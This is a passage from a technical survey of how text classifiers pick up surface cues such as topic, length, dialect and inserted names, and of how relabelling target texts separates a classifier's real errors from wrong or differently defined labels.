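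If the check finds an imbalance, the developer can delete texts until both classes are equally common in every length band. In the invented corpus, that would leave only ten reviews under 25 words, too few to teach the classifier much about short texts or to test it on them. The developer would then need to collect and label more short texts.

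## Controlled experiments on topic, style and other surface cues

Like length, topic, dialect, slang and the names of particular people can predict a label in a source corpus. If such a cue correlates with the label in the training texts, or if a researcher can read it off the model's internal vectors, the classifier could use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change the cue while keeping the correct label fixed and see whether the classifier's decisions change.

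### Genre and topic

A genre classifier is meant to sort texts by form and purpose, whatever their subject, into classes such as news reports, product reviews and instructions. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) measured how much such classifiers depend on subject in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*. They collected almost 1.7 million texts in six genres, each from a different source. Reviews came from Amazon, for example, and encyclopedic articles from Wikipedia. They then scored every text on 25 topics using a topic model, which infers subjects from words that tend to occur together.

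For each topic, such as sport, they built two training sets of equal size with equal numbers of texts per genre. The on-topic set contained the texts that scored highest for sport, and the off-topic set contained those that scored lowest. They fine-tuned one classifier on each set and tested both on other texts about sport. All texts were extracts of 1,000 characters, which largely ruled out length as an explanation. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 25 topics.

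| Model and training texts per genre | Trained on-topic | Trained off-topic | Off-topic plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| BERT-large, 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |

The loss was 25 to 30 points with 30 training texts per genre and about 16 points with 1,000. Both training sets came from the same six sources and used the same labels, so the change of topic probably caused the loss. The experiment does not show how topic affects the classifiers' decisions. The opinion pieces in the collection lean towards politics, for instance, so a classifier may have learned to treat political words as a sign of opinion. It may also have seen too few sports words to recognise a match report.

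For the last column, Roussinov and Sharoff tried to supply the missing combinations of genre and topic by generating texts. For each genre, they trained a small version of the language model T5 on only the off-topic texts to turn ten keywords into a text of that genre. They then gave these generators keywords from texts about sport and added the resulting sports reviews, sports instructions and so on to the classifier's training set.

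Training on synthetic texts about the new topic recovered roughly a fifth of the lost performance. On one topic the score rose from 57.6 to 73.0, while on others it hardly changed. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the genre labels of the synthetic texts, and texts generated without control over the topic did not help either. The classifier evidently needed examples of the new topic with correct genre labels. Where a topic occurred almost entirely in one genre, as law did in news, the generators produced poor texts for the other genres. Much better generators exist now, so larger gains may be possible.

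Large language models that learn a genre distinction from examples in a prompt have the same weakness. Roussinov and Sharoff gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify another text. Its accuracy was 83% with on-topic examples and 42% with off-topic ones, compared with 88% for people. Guessing would give 50%, but they ran only 72 such trials, so a score slightly below 50% may be due to chance.

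A larger follow-up by Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, used 250 test texts per model. GPT-4o fell from 90.4% to 68.8% when the examples were off-topic, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.4% to 75.6%. A detailed prompt that told the models to ignore topic and length and to judge by tone, sentence structure and purpose raised the off-topic scores to 76.0% for GPT-4o and 82.0% for Claude. Roussinov and colleagues report results for this prompt only with off-topic examples, so part of the gain may come from a clearer description of the task rather than from less reliance on topic. They also deliberately left the genres undefined, whereas a user who asked whether a text was a review would give the model much more information. Newer models have replaced all of those tested.

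### Two cues that always agree

When two cues always indicate the same label in the training data, a classifier may learn either one, as with meaning and length in the hypothetical film reviews. One set of experiments examined which cue a model learns. In the simplest case, researchers fine-tuned a language model to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose.

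| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, class X | test |
| **English** | test | training, class Y |

The prompt said only that each passage belonged to category X or Y. The test texts were Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned to recognise the language would put the Spanish prose in X and the English code in Y, while one that had learned to recognise code would do the opposite. The model classified the texts by language.

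The researchers repeated the contest with 37 features, among them emotional tone, formality, hedging and lying, in 663 pairs. Another language model wrote the passages on a shared pool of topics, so the classifier could not use topic to tell the classes apart. The researchers gave each feature a strength, a number like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts which feature wins and by what margin, measured in log-odds and averaged over the two test combinations. If language beat code by 3, the classifier would follow language with odds of about e³, or 20 to 1.

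Feature strengths calculated without the result for a given pair correctly predicted which of the two features the model would classify by in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes, which leave the model itself unchanged. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. For instance, after training on emotional lies and unemotional truths, the model classified an unemotional passage by its tone even though every sentence in it was false. The 37 features did not include whether an opinion was favourable or unfavourable, so the rank of that feature is unknown.

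For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Let m be the average vector of all passages, let a be the shift that Spanish adds and English subtracts, and let b be the shift that code adds and prose subtracts. Spanish code then lies at m + a + b and English prose at m − a − b. A simple probe scores passages along the line between these two points, whose direction is a + b. Spanish prose lies at m + a − b, and its score relative to m is

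(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

Whenever a is longer than b, the score is positive, which means "same class as Spanish code". The probe therefore classifies by whichever feature moves the average vector further, regardless of its relevance to the intended task.

Fine-tuned models depart from this rule. Some features that barely change the average vector, such as a single random string inserted in the passage, affected them far more than the calculation predicts. The rank correlation between a feature's strength for probes and for fine-tuned models was 0.63, so a cue that misleads one kind of classifier may not mislead the other as much.

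When the prompt named the intended feature, for example by asking the model to judge only how many specific figures a passage contained, fine-tuned models usually based their predictions more on that feature. The predictions of probes that averaged over the passage's vectors hardly changed, because the instruction barely affected those vectors. A prompt that states the task may therefore make a fine-tuned language model somewhat less reliant on surface cues, but an ordinary BERT classifier has no such prompt.

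After one of the missing combinations was added to the training texts with the correct label, the classifier classified the last unseen combination correctly in 69% of pairs. This failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, as changing the random seed did in McCoy and colleagues' tests. About 40% of such runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label.

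Most of these results come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from cues that agreed perfectly in training, which natural cues seldom do. The ranking carried over well to several larger models. The researchers, who had AI agents do much of the work, think their overall account is about 80% likely to be right and expect at least one of their many conclusions to be wrong.

### Cues whose reliability varies between sources

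A developer with several source corpora can look for cues that predict the label better in one than in another. Invariant risk minimization does this automatically, and it is the training method with which Grunenwald and colleagues resisted planted shortcuts. Ordinary training pools all the texts and reduces the average error. Invariant risk minimization keeps the sources apart and adds a penalty whenever rescaling the classifier's scores would reduce the error in any one of them. It minimizes

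Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ(f) is the training error of classifier f on source e, w rescales its scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an inserted word agrees with the label in 70% of texts from one source and 90% from another. The best weight for that word, taken alone, is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first source and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single weight is best for both. If the word agreed with the label in 80% of texts from each source, its best weight would be 1.39 in both, and the penalty would not change it.

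Grunenwald and colleagues used these same percentages in a test of classifying book reviews as helpful or unhelpful. When the inserted word pointed to the wrong label in every test review, ordinary training scored 11.7% and invariant risk minimization 67.2%. Even a small difference between the sources was often enough for invariant risk minimization to start reducing the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. With no difference, the method could not separate the shortcut from a genuine cue and did no better than ordinary training.

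They also tested a naturally occurring cue, the gender of the person in a short biography, with classifiers that chose between two professions. The researchers selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of one training source and 80% of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with the new method. Ordinary training did worst on similar professions, averaging 28% on the five closest pairs and 58% on the five most distant. Gender evidently mattered more when the rest of the text distinguished the professions less clearly. The same could apply to short comments, which contain little other information, but the experiment did not vary length.

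A third test used actors' names as the cue, which already had associations from pretraining. The researchers inserted a name into 5% of the film reviews in training, usually Morgan Freeman in favourable reviews and Adam Sandler in unfavourable ones. They then tested each review three times.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
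| With the name that fits the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| With the misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Only the name differs between the rows, so this is direct evidence that the classifier used it. A name in one of every twenty training reviews was enough to change accuracy by 30 points. The stronger penalty removed most of that effect but made the classifier worse on unchanged reviews. A milder penalty, λ = 10, reduced accuracy less but left the classifier more dependent on names.

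In all these tests the researchers knew the shortcut and deliberately varied its reliability. Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier studies using naturally occurring sources found little or no benefit. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the encoder frozen, so their results may not hold for full fine-tuning.

### Learning to model the whole text

Most fine-tuned classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn P(y|x), the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier instead learns P(x|y), the probability of the text given a label. To build one, developers put a label marker in front of each training text and train a language model to predict every token that follows. To classify a new comment, they try each marker in turn, add up the log-probabilities of the comment's tokens and choose the label with the highest total.

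Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that shortcuts should harm generative classifiers less than discriminative ones. A generative classifier has to account for the whole text, whereas a discriminative one can stop learning once a shortcut separates the classes. Their main evidence comes from images, but they also ran tests on Civil Comments. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and identity mentioned, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. The generative classifier scored 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training, but its overall accuracy was much lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%. Part of the gain may come from flagging more comments as toxic, which would raise worst-group accuracy if the worst group consisted of toxic comments.

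Kasa, Raavi and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset in *Generative vs Discriminative* (2026). The table shows the largest models they trained from scratch. The "label last" version of GPT-2 also learns to predict every token, but its label marker comes after the text, so it classifies by predicting one final token.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
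| BERT, discriminative | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-2, generative | 90.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-2, label last | 92.1% | 54.0% |

With pretrained models, the generative version again came last, at 32.8%, but this time BERT (44.8%) beat the label-last version (40.6%). The smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which Kasa and colleagues attribute to the shortcut. But its other scores match those of a classifier that calls every comment harmless, so it had probably learned nothing useful about toxicity.

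Low accuracy on comments that mention a group does not prove that the classifier relies on the mention, because those comments may be harder to judge. Another experiment by Kasa and colleagues controls for this better. They had a language model rewrite short phrases about films from SST-2 in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, keeping the sentiment. They paired slang mostly with favourable phrases in the training data and assigned the styles at random in the test data.

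When 90% of the training phrases followed the pattern linking style to sentiment, accuracy in the worst combination of the two was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for the generative GPT-2, so both classifiers relied heavily on style. The shortcut does not explain the whole difference between them, because GPT-2 already did worse when style and sentiment were unrelated in training, but the gap widened as the link grew stronger. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Kasa and colleagues also compared closely matched small networks, using artificial numerical data rather than text, and the generative one again depended more on the shortcut.

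The two papers together do not support a general rule that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. A generative classifier models the whole text, including its style, so if slang is common in favourable training texts, slang in a complaint will make it more probable under the favourable label.

### Which words carry the decision

All these experiments alter the training corpus, but researchers can also study which words an ordinary classifier relies on in another corpus. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT on six review corpora. The losses on new corpora were often moderate. A classifier trained on IMDB's long film reviews had an F1 of 85.8 on the short texts of SST, compared with 90.1 for one trained on SST.

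They then scored each word's importance and checked the scores by hiding the highest-ranked words and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. The best method combined the model's attention weights with their gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each weight would affect the decision. Hiding the words this method ranked highest consistently lowered confidence more than hiding random ones, so the method found words that the classifier used.

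Random deletions reduced the IMDB classifier's confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.16 on long IMDB reviews and by 0.27 on the short SST texts. This fits the expectation that each word matters more in a short text.

Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that transferred classifiers rely mostly on words from their source corpus, but the four examples they print in support are mixed. For "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", a classifier trained on Yelp's restaurant reviews gave most weight to "behavior", while those trained on film reviews gave most weight to "funny". That fits the claim if "behavior" is typical of complaints about restaurant staff. In a grocery review, however, the classifier trained on groceries relied on "delicious", and the two trained on music products relied on "good" and "would recommend". These words express praise in almost any corpus, so a developer would want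 a classifier to rely on them. Four examples are also too few to establish how often transferred classifiers depend on the wrong words.

### Dialect and informal spelling

A classifier trained on one community's judgements can label another community's ordinary words and spellings as abusive. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave an early example from Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer. It rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic, although the second is a harmless way of saying the same thing in African American English. At least in this case, the score depended on wording as well as meaning, and one phrase was enough to decide it in such a short sentence.

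Sap and colleagues traced the problem to the training labels. For each tweet in two large Twitter corpora, they estimated the probability that it was in African American English or in the English more typical of white users. The probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first corpus and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the second. These correlations show only that the cue is present in the labels. The researchers then trained a classifier on each corpus and compared its errors on held-out tweets.

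| Corpus | Measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

In the smaller corpus, the classifier was more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English, even though it wrongly labelled nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive. Most of the tweets in that dialect were labelled "offensive", so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by using that label often. On a separate collection of tweets, the same classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 39% for African American English and 19% for white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average.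 The difference in error rates cannot be attributed to dialect alone, because the two groups of tweets may differ in subject and in how much swearing they contain.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

Sap and colleagues also varied what annotators were told about the tweets. In 42.5% of cases, annotators given no information about dialect said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they also drew attention to the author's likely race. The text was identical each time, so part of the association between dialect and label came from the annotation procedure. A classifier may learn such source labels correctly and still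 be wrong by the standards of the people who wrote the tweets, so this is a case of labelling shift as well as a shortcut.

The classifiers in these experiments predate BERT's wide adoption, but newer models also show dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested recent language models with pairs of tweets that express the same intent in African American and Standard American English. The models associated the African American versions with more negative traits, and the association was stronger when they saw both versions together. Naming the dialect increased the bias for some traits, although it had made human annotators more lenient. Further fine-tuning on such pairs reduced the average bias, but differences remained between individual tweets with the same intent. The models judged the writers' traits rather than toxicity, but because both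 tweets in a pair have the same intent, this test isolates the effect of dialect better than comparing error rates between groups does.

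## Relabelling the target texts one by one

Sap and colleagues' annotators judged the same tweets differently when their instructions changed. The labels in a target corpus can therefore be wrong, or right only under that corpus's instructions. An ordinary transfer test still counts every mismatch between the classifier's decision and the label as the classifier's mistake. In relabelling, reviewers, usually people but sometimes language models, judge each mismatched text again under a stated definition.

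Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews labels each of the invented comments below favourable, but the target corpus's annotators labelled each one unfavourable. In the source corpus, a text is favourable if the writer liked the film overall. The target annotators mark any comment containing a complaint as unfavourable.

| Comment | Second judgement, source definition | Second judgement, target definition | Cause of the mismatch |
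|---|---|---|---|
| "I want my two hours back" | unfavourable | unfavourable | classifier error |
| "Best film I've seen this year" | favourable | favourable | wrong given label |
| "Great fun, though too long" | favourable | unfavourable | different definitions |
| "Well, I finished it" | cannot tell | cannot tell | too little text |

Only "I want my two hours back" is a mistake that better training or a better threshold could fix. "Best film I've seen this year" needs a corrected label. For "Great fun, though too long", the people using the classifier have to choose a definition. "Well, I finished it" doesn't contain enough information for a person or a classifier to label it.

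*Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) quotes a tweet about an Australian cooking show that was labelled "sexist". In it, the user tells a contestant "It's not just you, Kat". The annotators may have known the conversation around the tweet, or they may have made a mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the tweet cannot tell which.

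### The procedure

A relabelling that can separate these four causes has six steps.

1. Draw target texts at random, run the classifier on them, and divide them into matches and mismatches between its decision and the given label.
2. Write down the source corpus's definition of each class, with rules for borderline cases. The classifier learned this definition, so its mistakes should count as mistakes under it.
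3. Mix matches and mismatches together, and hide both the classifier's decision and the given label.
4. Have at least two reviewers judge each text separately, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer.
5. Measure how well the reviewers agree, then let them discuss the texts on which they differ.
6. Reveal the decisions and labels and count each combination. Where the classifier was right and the given label disagreed, judge the text again under the target corpus's definition.

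Corpora often lack the written definition that step 2 requires. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators had never published definitions, so Larson and Leach read 1,000 pages from each category and wrote their own. They settled some borderline cases by counting. For example, cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages in their sample, so they ruled that cheques belong under "budget".

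For step 5, the raw share of agreement is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two reviewers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 80% of the comments favourable at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Fleiss's kappa extends this correction for chance to more than two reviewers.

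### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier trained on film reviews labels 400 comments from a streaming site, and 280 of its labels match the given ones. Reviewers judge all 120 mismatches and a random 100 of the matches. They find the classifier right in 42 mismatches and wrong in 60, and they cannot decide the other 18. In 5 of the 100 matches, the classifier and the given label are both wrong. At that rate, about 14 of the 280 matches are wrong.

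| | Texts | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the given label | 280 | about 266 | about 14 | 0 |
| Decision differs from the given label | 120 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| All | 400 | about 308 | about 74 | 18 |

The classifier's accuracy is 70% (280/400) against the given labels and 81% (308/382) against the new judgements, which cover only the comments that the reviewers could decide. Counting the 18 undecidable comments as errors would lower the second figure to 77%.

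Reviewing only the mismatches would have given an accuracy of (280 + 42)/382, or 84%. This shortcut biases the accuracy estimate upwards, because it can turn an apparent error into a correct decision but never the reverse. The estimate of 14 wrong matches is based on only five texts, so it has a wide margin of error, but it is still better than assuming zero.

The table also shows that, under the source definition, the given labels are wrong for about 42 + 14 = 56 of the 382 decidable texts, or 15%, while the classifier is wrong for 19%. Suppose the reviewers apply the target corpus's definition to the 42 texts and find that it supports the given label in 26 of them. The other 16 labels are wrong under both definitions. If the streaming site wants the target corpus's definition, the classifier's decisions on those 26 texts are errors, and its accuracy falls to about 282/382, or 74%, if nothing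 else changes.

### Label errors within a single corpus

Most published relabelling studies use in-domain test sets. They show how common wrong labels are, but not how many of a classifier's errors on a new corpus come from wrong labels.

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a version of BERT on HateXplain, whose posts are labelled normal, offensive or hate speech. The classifier's prediction differed from the given label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience of hate-speech detection reviewed those posts and found 335 of the labels doubtful. For instance, some posts labelled normal insulted an identity group, and some labelled hate speech had no clear target. Without those 335 posts, mean accuracy over five training runs rose from 0.696 to 0.814.

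Deleting any 335 of the 597 mismatches, even at random, would raise accuracy from 69% to 83%, so the rise is not itself evidence of bad labels. The evidence for bad labels is the reviewers' judgement, and they examined only posts where the classifier and the label disagreed. Eilertsen and colleagues also accept that some of the 335 may be legitimate differences of opinion rather than mistakes.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. They trained a model on each dataset and flagged the labels that were least plausible given its predictions. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the largest datasets, and chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. The researchers counted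 a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true figure could be higher because nobody checked the items that the model had not flagged.

Sentiment labels are less clear-cut than the average suggests. Of the 25,000 film reviews in IMDB's test set, the model flagged 1,310, and 725 of those (2.9% of the test set) met the definition of an error. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of them, and no answer had a majority for the other 552. Clear mistakes thus make up about 0.7% of the test set, and reviews that readers could not agree on 2.2%. In a sample of 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews, 732 labels counted as errors, and a majority chose the opposite label for 302 of them. These are mostly full reviews, so the share without a clear answer could well be higher among one-line comments.

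Automatic flagging can also miss consistent errors because, as Larson and Leach point out, it assumes errors are rare. If annotators consistently file memos under "letter", a model trained on their labels will also label memos as letters with high confidence, so the mistakes won't be flagged. Larson and Leach therefore had seven students read all 400,000 pages over about two years and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria for its category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

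Relabelling showed that 10.5% of the labels were faulty. For 5.2% of pages, none of the 16 categories fitted. Another 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Among letters the error rate was 31%, mostly because the distinction between letters and memos is unclear. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.74.

The best published model disagrees with the given labels on only 1.2% of test pages. If a tenth of those labels are wrong, the model must agree with most of the wrong ones, so a review of its mismatches would miss nearly all of them. The worked example has 14 such cases, in which the classifier and the label match but are both wrong.

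### Language models as error detectors

Labels that may be wrong can be flagged without training a model on them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) averaged the answers of four language models, each used with four prompts. The models decided whether a text is consistent with its source, such as a summary with its article. The examples came from four datasets, with 160 drawn from each. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the averaged answer differed from the given label, without seeing the label or the models' answer.

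| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label wrong, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC, fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

When the models' predictions differed from the labels, the reviewers agreed with the models 62% of the time on BEGIN but only 28% of the time on PAWS. The models were therefore useful for finding suspect labels but not reliable enough to correct them automatically. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels that differed from their predictions were wrong. Newer models would probably be right more often.

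Correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. A DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned on other examples from the same four datasets fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and from second place to eighth. It had probably learned some of the datasets' labelling mistakes, which raised its score until the reviewers corrected them.

The new ranking is also biased. Nahum and colleagues kept the given label wherever the language models agreed with it, so mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators remained and still count in the models' favour. GPT-4 was one of the four models used to choose which labels to review. Membership of this group cannot explain the whole gain, because the AUROC of GPT-4o, which was not in the group, also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91. But GPT-4o may still have benefited from the method, since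 similar models may make similar mistakes.

### Relabelling and redefining across corpora

In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on other corpora. They fine-tuned BERT on each of the Waseem, Davidson, Founta and HateXplain collections. To find training texts that might be misleading a classifier, they tested it on 500 carefully checked examples. For each example it got wrong, they took the 10 or 20 most similar training texts that had the wrongly predicted label. Repeated rounds of this selected 6% of the Davidson texts and 49% of the Waseem texts. GPT-4o then relabelled the selected texts.

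Training on GPT-4o's labels lowered the F1 score in 9 of the 12 transfers from one of these corpora to another. Relabelling the target corpora in the same way then raised the score in 11 of the 12, by up to 0.04, and in 7 it was higher than with the original labels. Labelling was evidently more consistent between the relabelled corpora, as one would expect when the same model has labelled parts of both, whether or not its labels are correct. Almohaimeed and colleagues warn that language models had not yet reached expert level on veiled hate, though current models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

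Almohaimeed and colleagues also describe a mismatch of definitions. The four training corpora count all harmful speech as positive. Three further test corpora, built to study implicit hate, count only veiled hate as positive and put open hate in the negative class with harmless posts. A classifier that flags a slur, as it was trained to, is therefore marked wrong on these three corpora. For this reason, they put more weight on the true-positive rate in these tests, since open hate does not affect it.

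A classifier can raise its true-positive rate by flagging more posts. When the researchers deleted the selected texts from the Davidson training data, the true-positive rate on IHC, an implicit-hate corpus, rose from 0.598 to 0.851, while F1 stayed at 0.56. Telling whether the classifier improved or only flagged more posts would require relabelling the negative posts under the broader definition.

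Jin and colleagues tried to measure the effects of definition and text separately. Their method sorts hateful posts by the group they attack, given only the names of the groups and a collection of unlabelled posts. It gathers words related to each name, uses them to label the posts it is most confident about, and trains BERT on those posts. Jin and colleagues treat the gathered words as the class definition, so they can take the definition from one corpus and the training posts from another. The table shows results on SBIC, a collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites.

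| Training posts | Definition words | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | from Waseem | 69.8% | 58.3 |
| Waseem | from SBIC | 75.1% | 57.8 |
| SBIC | from SBIC | 81.4% | 76.6 |

The definition accounts for 5.3 points of the loss in accuracy and the posts for 6.3. The posts account for 18.8 points of the loss in macro-F1, and the definition for none. The measures differ because macro-F1 gives each group equal weight and the Waseem posts contain the word "Asian" only four times. With Waseem posts and SBIC words, the classifier never predicted the Asian group.

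The posts are short, averaging 17 words in Waseem and 20 in SBIC, and the test is out of domain. But a list of related words only roughly approximates annotators' instructions, and no person judged any post again, so the result does not show how often the two sets of annotators would have disagreed about the same post.

### People as a yardstick

Another way to check a target corpus's labels is to have people do the same task and score their answers against those labels. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* for SQuAD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. They built new test sets from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews, following the original collection procedure almost exactly and matching the length of the passages, so the sets differed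 mainly in the source of their text.

The researchers themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500 training examples. The score is an F1 based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Source of new passages | Average loss, over 100 models | Loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

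Poor reference answers or impossible questions would have lowered people's scores too, so these flaws can explain only a small part of the models' loss on Reddit and Amazon. People also scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions than on the original ones, so the change of source probably explains little of even their 3.0-point loss on Amazon.

This is the strongest evidence that models can fail on texts from elsewhere while people, judged by the same standard, do not. However, it comes from question answering with models from 2020 or earlier, and because the passages were matched in length, it is not evidence about short texts. People might have much more trouble with one-line comments than they did with the Amazon passages.

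A blind relabelling also shows, without extra work, how often people agree with the given labels. In the worked example, the reviewers agree with the given label on about 326 of the 382 decidable comments (the 266 correct matches and the 60 classifier errors), or 85%. The classifier agrees with the given label on 280, or 73%. It is therefore 12 points behind the reviewers, although it is 27 points short of full agreement with the labels.

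### From sorted errors to a tested cue

Once reviewers have confirmed which decisions are wrong, they can sort the errors by what the texts have in common. For example, Larson and Leach found that some pages in their collection say only that the image is not available online. Of the 494 pages containing the phrase "image not available", 375 are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels put all 54 test pages with this phrase under "advertisement", including 11 that had other labels. Because these pages contain almost no other text, there is little doubt that the classifiers relied on the phrase.

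Comments usually contain several possible cues. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 24 of the 60 confirmed errors among the mismatches (40%) involve comments that name an actor. That share means little without the corresponding share for correct decisions. If 19 of the 95 correct decisions in the sample of matches (20%) also involve such comments, names are twice as common among the errors. The reviewers should then check the pattern on fresh comments, because comparing dozens of features will turn up some that differ by chance.

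A pattern that holds up may still not be the cause of the errors. Comments that name an actor may also be more sarcastic, or praise the actor while panning the film. To test the name itself, the reviewers would replace it with "the lead" in all 24 comments and run the classifier again. If 20 decisions become correct, the classifier was relying on names, but if 22 stay wrong, something else caused the errors. The same edit on correctly classified comments would show whether names had been helping there. Grunenwald and colleagues' test with inserted actors' names worked this way.

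Larson and Leach also examined another cue, the identification codes stamped on 92% of the pages because the pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies. A classifier that received only features of the codes chose the right category for 69% of pages, which shows only that ordinary classifiers could be using them. When the researchers removed the codes, a leading model's score fell by 11 percentage points, which is good evidence that it had relied on them.

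An edit can also change a classifier's decision simply because the result looks odd. A useful control is to edit something that should not affect the decision. In a separate check, Larson and Leach replaced personal details on 445 CVs with invented ones, and an image classifier kept the same decision on every page. That check used a single category and does not prove that removing codes is equally harmless, but it shows that altering part of a page does not necessarily change a classifier's decision.

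### Contrast sets and counterfactual revision

Some researchers build whole test sets from edited texts. In counterfactual revision, a person changes a text just enough to reverse its correct label. "Worth it for the ending" might become "Not even worth it for the ending". *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced the method for film reviews and sentence pairs. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test example, written by people who know the dataset well, and the edits usually change the label.

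Both methods reveal when a classifier relies on cues that the edit leaves in place. The two comments about the ending have nearly the same length, subject and style, but opposite labels. A classifier that judges by length alone gives both the same label, so it gets one right in every such pair and scores 50%. It scores zero on a stricter measure that counts a pair only if both versions are labelled correctly. A classifier that is right on 90% of originals and 80% of revisions gets both right in 70% to 80% of pairs.

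Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that classifiers trained on only the original texts or only the revised ones did worse on the other kind, and that training on both largely removed the difference. Gardner and colleagues found that models scored lower on contrast sets than on the original test sets. Since the edited texts came from the corpora the models had trained on, these results show that a classifier can fail on small changes to familiar texts, but they don't show how it will do on another corpus.

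The edits can introduce cues of their own. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, traced a classifier's decisions back to individual words and found previously undescribed artifacts in the sentiment data of both projects. People who make many small edits to reverse opinions may reuse the same few words. If a classifier learns to recognise those words, training on the revised texts replaces one shortcut with another.

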